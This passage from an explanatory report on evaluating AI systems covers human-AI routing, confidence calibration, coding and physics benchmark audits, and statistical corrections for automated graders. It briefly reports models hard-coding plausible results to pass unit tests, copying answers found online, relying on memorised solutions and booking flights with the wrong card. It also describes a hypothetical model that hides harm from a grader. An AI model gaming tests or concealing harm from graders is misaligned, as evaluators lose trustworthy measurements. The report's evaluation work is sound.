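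The raters were also not experts, who might have resisted the AI's mistakes better. However, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) report in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that wrong advice from a language model lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points in the trial of 44 physicians trained in AI literacy. That trial measured performance differently, but it suggests that the loss is not only a problem for untrained people.

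### Why routing gained so little

Even when raters get no help, there must be a way to choose between their answers and the AI's. Routing by the AI's confidence had worked on Jain's fact-checking task. Shi and colleagues tested it in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method, and human-model pairing.

The team tried three routing rules. The first used whichever answer had the higher confidence. The second used the human answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used a statistical model to predict from both confidence scores whether each answer was right. For each configuration, the team reported the rule that worked best on the test items, which makes routing look better than it would in practice, because an evaluator would have to choose a rule in advance. Routing still scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the person or the AI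 alone.

That comparison is demanding because the better judge varied between datasets, and an evaluator might not know which one to use. Compared with Sonnet alone, routing between Sonnet and unassisted committees raised accuracy on the test items by 0.9 points, out of a possible 12.1. The gain was largest on factual questions, where the best rule raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. This fits Jain's result. On SafeAgentBench, the same kind of routing reached at most 79.3%, while always using the committee's answer would have given 84.7%.

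Some of the rules relied almost entirely on one judge. With Gemini and unassisted committees, the statistical model chose the AI's answer every time, and the threshold rule chose it for 98% of items. An organisation could truthfully say that such a system combines human and AI judgment even though people have almost no influence on the results.

### Calibrated confidence can still be useless

Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match the rate of correct answers, so that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. They discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

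| | Six right verdicts | Four wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Score A | 60% confidence | 60% confidence |
| Score B | 95% confidence | 90% confidence |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but can't show which verdicts a person should check. Score B is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 92% would send exactly the four wrong verdicts to a person. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a score like A to show why good calibration is not enough.

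Evaluators can often improve calibration by rescaling the scores, for example by turning every 95% into 70%. But if rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, a threshold can only separate the same groups as before. Calibration still matters for a rule that compares the AI's confidence with a person's, since both must use the same scale. Shi and colleagues found that after rescaling, the scores looked well calibrated across all the datasets together because overconfidence on one task partly cancelled underconfidence on another. Within individual datasets, confidence and accuracy still typically differed by 14 to 18 points.

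The area under the curve, which Agarwal and colleagues used for their chest X-ray AI, also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Stated confidence scored 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and agreement among the three human raters scored 0.64. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a score of 0.71 that was wrong on 25% of questions. It had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce errors to 5% of the answers it kept. A grader with a similar score would have to send more than half of its correct verdicts to people to reach the same error rate.

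Better discrimination would not be enough either, because low confidence can mean that an item is hard for everyone. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people won 33 disagreements with Sonnet and lost 17 on CulturalBench, but won 11 and lost 17 on the reasoning puzzles. A router has to predict where the person is more likely than the AI to be right, which is harder than predicting where the AI is likely to be wrong.

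Confident mistakes are a particular problem for safety. On unsafe SafeAgentBench tasks, the rule that used the more confident answer missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet gave the same wrong verdict all five times. The team also tried a router that ignored confidence, in which another AI model read each question and decided whether a person or an AI should answer it. In the robot-safety and deception datasets, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by both versions of this router and by routing based on the consistency of repeated answers. In the other five datasets, only 3% to 4% were missed by all three methods.

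An evaluator who uses the grader's confidence to choose transcripts for expert review should therefore also include a sample of transcripts on which the grader was certain, just as they should include a sample of unflagged ones.

### Measuring overlap before choosing a second judge

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how much an AI's errors overlap with their clinicians' errors before adopting it. Clinicians record their diagnoses without seeing the AI's, and the hospital counts how often both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. It then repeats the count with clinicians who can see the AI's advice. People evaluating AI systems could do the same with transcripts that have known answers, and should look in particular at whether experts catch fewer of the grader's errors when they see its advice.

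Committees with and without AI help must be the same size for a fair comparison. In an early version of Shi and colleagues' analysis, leftover data gave the unassisted committees an average of 7.26 ratings per FACTS question, against about 3.15 for the assisted ones. Larger committees are more accurate, so the AI help looked worse than it was. Software had also discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings on CulturalBench because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. Until the team corrected it, this error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on that dataset.

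When errors are rare, checking whether clinicians and an AI err on the same cases requires a large sample. Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases, the AI in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, so the overlap is about twice the independent rate. They suggest rejecting an AI if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the independent rate, and testing more cases if the result is too uncertain. At these error rates, however, even an AI whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

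## Experts checking automated scores in coding and physics

Comparing how often an automated grader and an expert are right makes sense only if both are answering the same question and the answer key is correct. In coding tests, software checks whether a program works, while experts often also ask whether other people could maintain it. In physics tests, experts have found many errors in the answer keys. Choosing between the grader and the expert doesn't resolve either kind of disagreement.

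### Working code that nobody would merge

Maintainers of open-source software projects review each proposed change to the code (a patch) and decide whether to merge it into the official version. Coding evaluations for AI usually replace this review with unit tests, short programs that run the new code and check its results.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compares automated scoring with expert judgment on 18 real tasks from two large projects. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each task. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model couldn't see the unit tests, which came from the developer who had originally solved the task.

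The model's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then examined 15 patches by hand for five kinds of failure and found that none was ready to merge.

| Kind of failure | Among 4 patches that passed the tests | Among 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 100% | 91% |
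| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

Passing the unit tests was a good sign that the core function worked, but it indicated little about the other four qualities, since failures in those were about as common among patches that passed as among those that didn't. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original task had taken.

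METR warns that the sample is small, and only four of its patches passed. If half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. Both projects also have stricter standards for documentation and testing than most software, and METR made little effort to adapt the agent to them.

### Maintainers as judges

In March 2026, METR reported a larger study, this time with real maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. Based on the counts for individual models, 265 of the patches appear to have passed the unit tests and 31 to have failed. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection.

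The maintainers accepted about a third to a half of the patches that had passed, depending on the model. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. This precaution matters because reviewers seem to hold AI code to a higher standard. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would probably accept a human's addition to a project's tests without further explanation if it had passed the automated checks, compared with 61.5% for an AI's addition.

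However, the maintainers knew the grader's result. Their usual automated checks didn't work on old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated test. If this influenced their reviews, it probably made them more lenient, and reviewers who hadn't been told would have rejected even more patches.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

A maintainer's rejection doesn't prove that a patch is worse than what people normally write, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

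Good human code also gets rejected sometimes, so METR corrected each model's acceptance rate by dividing it by the human rate of 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a corrected score of 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. The test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

Before correcting for reviewers' strictness, the models scored 34.9 percentage points lower in maintainers' reviews than on unit tests. The correction reduced the gap to 24.2 points, so strictness accounts for almost a third of it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

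The correction is only approximate. The human acceptance rate is based on just 47 patches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A raw score of 34% could therefore mean a corrected score anywhere from 43% to 63%. Maintainers may also have recognised human patches that were already part of their project, which would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the AI models look worse than they were.

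METR also tried a looser criterion, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being merged. About 85% of the human patches met a nearly identical one, so the looser criterion removes much of the disagreement over finishing touches. The AI models' corrected scores were still only about half of their test scores.

Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that AI coding agents had written to make software run faster. Nine either brought no significant improvement or made performance worse. For a property like speed, timing the program is more reliable than having an expert read the code.

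### What a failed test proves

METR's main calculation assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the unit tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks. They found acceptable code on only one task. This supports the assumption, but METR didn't pick the patches at random, and with so few tasks, the true rate of tasks with acceptable code could be as high as 19%.

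OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more reason to doubt automated scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one task, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. Other tests checked for features that the task descriptions left out.

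These flaws would affect about 16% of the whole set even if every task outside the audit were sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

OpenAI's figure doesn't directly contradict METR's check. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad, so there may be far fewer wrongly rejected patches than flawed tasks. If METR's assumption is wrong, the maintainers' scores for the models are too low and the gap is somewhat smaller than reported. METR's results changed little when it allowed for the error rate in its own small check. The low acceptance rate among patches that passed doesn't depend on the assumption.

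### No chance to revise

One objection to the comparison is that the models had only one attempt, while human developers revise patches that are sent back with comments. Many of the human patches had probably been revised this way.

METR agrees that this was not a fair contest between people and AI, and thinks that better instructions or feedback could fix many of the problems with the models' code. It claims only that a model with a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified can't be assumed to resolve 60% of real software issues on its own. It does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, or argue against using unit tests to compare models.

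The objection explains only some of the rejections. A model could probably correct its formatting if someone pointed out the project's rules. But maintainers also rejected patches that didn't solve the problem or that broke other parts of the program. Unit tests are supposed to catch these faults, but they missed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found core faults in more of its passing patches.

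Whether the gap matters depends on what an evaluator wants to know. It makes sense to count a patch with no documentation as unfinished when deciding how much work a company can hand over to a model. But attackers don't need documentation, so an expert testing whether a model could write a working cyberattack would understate how dangerous the model is by marking its code down for untidiness.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the acceptance rates don't describe current models.

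### Answers that corrected the experts

In physics, experts have more often found that automated scores were too low. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, answered 49 of the 50 correctly.

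Chandra and colleagues designed the test to make scoring simple. Two physicists can write the same formula in very different ways, and an AI judge might fail to recognize that the versions are equivalent, so the team gave values for the quantities in each problem and asked for a number wherever possible.

The first scores were still too low, because several more of Astra's answers didn't match the key. The team examined these cases more closely, consulted the experts, and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case.

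The experts could settle these disputes by rechecking a calculation, which is much more reliable than taking a second look at a mammogram. They still risked being anchored by the answers they had seen, which a physicist who had seen neither answer could have avoided. Some experts had also used AI tools to solve their own problems. In those cases, agreement between Astra and the key is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because both could contain the same mistake.

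Some disagreements came from the wording of the problems. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and the team accepted the different choices models had made.

Astra failed only one problem, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The intended solution included a time delay and derivatives of fractional order, which stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation". Chandra and colleagues concede that this might seem unfair, but they would have accepted any equation that visibly fitted the curve, and no model found one.

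### Rechecking only the failures

Such errors are common in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 250 questions, taken from four tests, on which GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong.

| Source of the error | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed question or answer key | 143 | 57.2% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 38.0% |
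| Model was wrong | 12 | 4.8% |

One scoring program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, an equal value. In another case, the answer key had the right formula but a mistake in the final arithmetic.

The reviewers were PhD students who could see the answer key, the model's response and an AI's preliminary opinion before they judged. Two of them reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which went to a third review. In 34 of those 56, neither reviewer blamed the model, and they disagreed only over whether the question or the grader was at fault.

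On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, correction raised GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy from 47.3% to 78.7%. The team had removed 86 of the 202 questions, and the model had failed all 86 in a separate run. The original score is equivalent to about 96 correct answers out of 202, and the corrected one to about 91 out of 116, so the whole increase comes from having fewer questions.

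Removing a question with a wrong answer key is reasonable, but the reviewers started from the model's failures, as Kirgis and colleagues did when looking for faults in airline tasks, and didn't check the 104 questions the model had apparently got right. Suppose a key contains ten errors, and a model answers eight of those questions correctly and repeats the key's mistake on the other two. Checking only the failures will uncover eight errors but leave two undeserved points in the score.

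Ansari and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a test of condensed matter physics, where experts reviewed all 50 questions regardless of how the model had answered. The experts were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. They repaired 29 questions and removed one, and the model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which is too large a rise to be explained by the removed question alone.

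OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own views before seeing the AI analysis. After further review of disagreements, the engineers' final count was 249 broken tasks.

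The engineers and the agents differed most on tests so weak that incomplete code could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Such tests make models look better than they are. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that advice after the audit.

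### Different behaviour behind the same score

A correct answer key still doesn't show how a model reached its answer. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine AI models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, for a total of 21,730 attempts. On some of these tests, they used an AI tool to search the transcripts for specific behaviours, then checked by hand a sample of what it flagged.

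In eight cases on a web research test, the model found the official answer online instead of working it out. On two scientific tests, some models wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the unit tests. Like the cheating in AISI's hacking tests, this doesn't show up in the final score.

Failing scores can hide equally important differences. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web tests give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while trying. In their own transcripts, they found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. If an expert only corrected wrong passes and fails, the scores would still not show these differences, because the scale doesn't record harm.

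The transcripts also showed that many failures had causes outside the model. On three of the tests, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacle may not have caused every one of these failures, but the attempts are worth rerunning before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

Reading a model's reasoning can cast doubt on an answer that both the grader and an expert would accept. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's published release notes. The patch passed, and a maintainer who reviewed only the code couldn't have told that the model had relied on its memory of the real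 solution.

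## Correcting an automated grader with a random sample of expert labels

Evaluators often need to know how frequently a model misbehaves, and they can estimate this without settling the verdict on every transcript. The grader scores all the transcripts, and experts label a random sample without seeing the grader's scores. The evaluator then uses the differences between the two sets of verdicts on that sample to correct the grader's total. Both sets of judgments stay intact because the experts can't anchor on the grader's scores and nobody overrides individual verdicts.

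Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Count each verdict of "harmful" as 1 and each verdict of "harmless" as 0. Then

corrected rate = grader's average over all items + average of (expert − grader) in the sample.

The grader's average is precise but biased, because the grader makes mistakes. The second term estimates this bias. Over many repetitions, the corrected rate averages out to the rate the experts would have found by reading everything, even if the grader is poor.

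### A worked example

Suppose a grader flags 6% of 10,000 transcripts as harmful. Experts then label a separate random sample of 500 transcripts from the same tests, and the grader scores those too.

| Sample of 500 | Grader flags | Grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts flag | 24 | 21 |
| Experts pass | 6 | 449 |

In the sample, the experts flag 45 transcripts (9%) and the grader flags 30 (6%), so the grader's rate is 3 percentage points too low. Adding 3 points to the grader's 6% rate for the full set gives a corrected rate of 9%.

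The uncertainty has two parts:

variance = (variance of the grader's verdicts) ÷ N + (variance of the differences) ÷ n,

where N is the number of transcripts with only a grader's verdict and n is the size of the expert sample. The variance of the grader's verdicts is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. The difference is +1 for the 21 transcripts the grader missed, −1 for its 6 false alarms and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 27 ÷ 500 − 0.03² = 0.0531. The total is

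0.0564 ÷ 10,000 + 0.0531 ÷ 500 = 0.000112.

The square root of this variance is about 1.06 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.1 points. The expert labels alone would also give an estimate of 9%, but with a margin of 2.5 points. Without the grader, experts would need to label about 730 transcripts to reach 2.1 points, so the grader saves them about 230 labels. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small expert sample, so grading another 100,000 transcripts automatically would hardly reduce it.

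The correction doesn't find the harmful transcripts that the grader missed. At these rates, about 900 of the 10,000 transcripts are harmful, and the grader's 600 flags include about 480 of them. An evaluator who wants to read the other roughly 420 still has to look for them.

A very inaccurate grader can make the corrected rate less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much weight the grader gets. A weight of 0 uses only the expert labels, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In the example, the best weight is about 0.72, which narrows the margin slightly, to 2.0 points.

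Blinding the experts to the grader's verdicts matters because any copying shrinks the differences that the correction depends on. If the experts saw the verdicts and accepted 10 of the grader's 21 misses, the corrected rate would fall from 9% to 7% and its margin would narrow to 1.7 points. The estimate would be further from the truth but look more precise. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked an AI judge against human labels, acknowledges this weakness in its own design, where the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

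### Why the sample must be random

Having experts check only the transcripts the grader flagged saves expert time and removes false alarms, but it doesn't correct for the cases the grader missed. In the example, experts would confirm 24 of the 30 flags, or 80%. Multiplying the grader's 6% rate by 0.8 gives 4.8%, about half the corrected rate, because the experts would never see the 21 transcripts the grader missed.

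*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for an automated judge's false alarms but not for the harmful responses it misses. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels on responses that the judge had flagged as harmful, and the labellers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases. The responses came from four models given harmful requests, most of them disguised or altered to get past the models' safeguards. One method of attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response most likely to be harmful, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers therefore multiply an attack's reported success rate by the share of flags that people confirm, which can only lower the rate. They didn't label unflagged responses because most were plain refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget.

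The same selection affects the study's main result, that four other safety judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. One judge had already mislabeled every harmless response in the set as harmful, so the set was unusually hard for the others. They would probably have done better on a random sample, although the study still gives good reason to distrust their scores for attacks.

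Checking only disputed cases has a similar problem. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers hand-labelled responses to prompts on which their AI judge had rated two similar models differently. They agreed with 91% of the judge's verdicts on whether a response was unsafe and 79% on whether a model had refused a harmless request. Choosing these prompts to get difficult cases is a sensible way to look for a judge's weak points, but the percentages don't show how often the judge errs on ordinary responses.

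If a case counts as disputed only when two AI graders disagree, the errors they share stay hidden. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes ten responses that people labelled harmful but an AI safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one. GPT-5.6-sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses where the first judge had been unsure. A second AI grader can therefore help with cases the first is unsure about but miss nearly all of its confident mistakes.

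### Correcting with known error rates

An older correction starts from the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. A grader's flags are a mixture of real problems and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

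Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the grader's sensitivity is 24 ÷ 45 = 53.3% and its specificity is 449 ÷ 455 = 98.7%. The corrected rate is 0.047 ÷ 0.520, which is again 9%. But the margin is about 3.2 points, wider than the 2.5 points from the expert labels alone, because the formula uses the sample only to estimate the grader's error rates and makes no use of the 9% harmful rate in the sample itself. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this formula in large samples.

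The advantage of the older method, the Rogan–Gladen formula, is that evaluators can reuse the labels. Suppose they measured a grader's error rates on an old set in which half of the transcripts were harmful. If those error rates still hold, the formula gives the right answer for a new batch in which 9% of the transcripts are harmful. Prediction-powered inference would be biased if it used the old labels, because the average difference between expert and grader depends on how common harm is. It needs a sample from the batch it is correcting.

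Lee and colleagues also worked out when the older correction is more precise than using the same number of expert labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the items are positive. By their formula, the requirement rises to about 93% when 9% are positive. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another test, AlpacaEval.

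*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction on 65,704 pairs of items drawn from different reviews of the same scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two items in each pair were similar. The researchers measured its sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) on 164 pairs with known answers, and had to assume that both rates were the same for all the other pairs.

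The formula can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible. This happens if a grader with a specificity of 96.8% flags fewer than 3.2% of items, and the reviewing study set such results to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the automated check flagged nothing in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 defects, which no correction based on the number of flags could have recovered.

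### When error rates differ between models

Reusing a grader's error rates can fail most badly when comparing models, which is also when it is most tempting, because it saves labelling each model's output separately. Suppose an old and a new model both behave harmfully in 9% of transcripts, but the new one hides the harm better, so the grader's sensitivity falls from 53% to 30%. The grader will flag only 3.9% of the new model's transcripts. Correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 5.0%, so the new model will look much safer than the old one.

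*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in real data. Two AI judges marked the answers that two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
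| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake in the raw scores much worse. The 95% intervals for the estimated differences between the models excluded zero, so a reader would have concluded with confidence that the weaker model was better.

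The reason is the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident error, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the lead by about a factor of three.

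Fiedler recommends estimating the denominator separately for each model before deciding whether the models can share error rates. A shared correction can mislead even if the models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judges' error rates did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still showed Qwen clearly ahead.

These questions had definite answers. Error rates for safety judgments may be even less stable, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack method and the kind of harm. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore have experts label a separate random sample of each model's outputs.

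### How many expert labels a grader can save

In the example, the grader made 500 expert labels worth about 730. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how large this saving can become. They assumed yes-or-no verdicts, random samples and an unlimited supply of free grading, and proved that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the expert labels by more than

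1 ÷ (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the grader's. In the example, r is 0.63, so 500 labels could never be worth more than about 820. To make them worth 5,000, the correlation would have to reach 0.95.

Their main result concerns judges no better than the model they grade. If the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model succeeds at its task, r² is at most 0.5, so the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

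Safety tests easily meet this condition because most transcripts are harmless. If a model behaves well 99% of the time, a program that passed every transcript without reading it would agree with the experts 99% of the time. Even a grader that agrees with them 98% of the time is therefore subject to the limit. The grader in the example agrees with the experts on 94.6% of transcripts, and the model behaves well in 91%, so the limit of two doesn't apply. A more general version of the theorem allows a factor of up to 3.3 here, but with the grader's actual correlation, the factor is 1.65.

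Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on two real datasets, one of multiple-choice questions and one of conversations. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They note that earlier studies of the method rarely found gains above 50%.

Evaluators can get around the limit by choosing tasks that are much easier to judge than to perform. A hacking test with a secret flag is an extreme case, because checking the flag takes no hacking skill. But judging whether a plan for a laboratory experiment would work may be nearly as hard as writing one. For tasks like that, evaluators of the strongest models will probably need about as many expert labels as they would without an automated grader, or half as many at best.

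Graders can still be useful beyond the factor in the theorem, because they can find harmful transcripts for people to read, even when a random sample would contain none.

### Failures too rare for a random sample

Suppose only 20 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful. A random sample of 500 will contain one of them on average, and has a 36% chance of containing none. If the experts find none, they can say with 95% confidence only that the harmful rate is below about 0.6%, which is three times the actual rate of 0.2%.

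Stratified sampling uses the grader to help choose which transcripts experts label. The evaluator divides the transcripts into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by the group's size. The next table gives one possible plan with the same 500 labels.

| Grader's verdict | Transcripts | Harmful | Labelled by experts | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 12 | 100 | 1 |
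| Doubtful | 900 | 7 | 250 | 3.6 |
| Confidently passed | 9,000 | 1 | 150 | 60 |

With simple random sampling, the estimated number of harmful transcripts has a standard error of about 19, nearly as large as the number itself. The stratified plan reduces the standard error to about 9. Its estimate is unbiased, unlike one based only on flagged transcripts, because every transcript has a known chance of being reviewed by an expert.

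But the plan depends on the grader putting nearly all the harmful transcripts in the first two groups. If it had confidently passed nine of the 20, the standard error would be about 23, larger than with simple random sampling. Each harmful transcript the experts found among the confident passes would add 60 to the estimate, and they would most likely find none. The ten confident misses in *Jev-as-a-Reward* show that a grader can make this kind of error. An evaluator who suspects such errors should move labels from the doubtful group to the confident passes, even though most of those labels will agree with the grader.

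If the experts find no harm in the 150 confident passes they label, up to 2% of all the confident passes, or about 180 transcripts, could still be harmful. A sampling plan that is good for finding harmful examples can therefore be poor for ruling out harm, so an evaluator should decide which purpose the labels serve before choosing a plan.

Experts' false alarms also do more damage when failures are rare. If experts wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless transcripts, they would flag about 50 of the 9,980 in this example, which is more than are really harmful. A second expert should confirm each flag before it enters the estimate, especially if the flag has a weight of 60.

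### How often AI safety judges agree with people

Recent studies usually report a single agreement figure for their AI judge, and the figures look reassuring. Some use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the person's labels for unsafe compliance agreed with the judge's with a kappa of 0.86. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses. The judge matched the human labels on 86.7% of them, and the experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.69.

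The second study describes its judge as rarely too strict because only 3.7% of its verdicts were false alarms. But that percentage is out of all 270 responses, most of which were unsafe. The study's other published figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe responses and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. In a test where only 5% of responses are harmful, most of the responses flagged by a judge with this false alarm rate would be safe.

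The mix of responses in the sample matters just as much when measuring how often the judge misses harmful responses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports human labels for 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had judged unsafe and 100 that it had judged safe. The labels matched the judge's verdicts 93% of the time. Of the judge's 14 errors, 13 were harmful responses that it had passed as safe, so the paper describes its harm rates as mild underestimates.

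That conclusion depends on how often the judge flags responses in the full set. The labels show that 99% of its flags and 13% of its passes were harmful. If it flags 10% of all responses, the true rate is

0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 13% = 21.6%,

more than twice what the judge reports. Half of the labelled sample came from flagged responses, so an unweighted agreement figure gives far too little influence to errors among the passes.

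An automated grader's agreement with experts can also vary widely between questions, which a single overall figure doesn't show. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, and a majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than the best judge alone. The vote's agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.97 for the criterion "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". An evaluator could leave "No Referral" to the AI judges and spend the experts' time on "Embellishes".

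An automated judge that agrees with expert labels 95% of the time can still rank two models incorrectly, because its errors on the other 5% could all raise one model's score and all lower the other's. Dorner and colleagues show that, without further information about the errors, the judge's raw scores reliably rank two models only if the models' true scores differ by more than 10 points.

### When experts disagree among themselves

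All of these corrections align the grader with the experts' labels. They don't help if the experts are answering the wrong question, and if the experts disagree, the result depends on whose labels are used. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that any disagreement has been settled beforehand.

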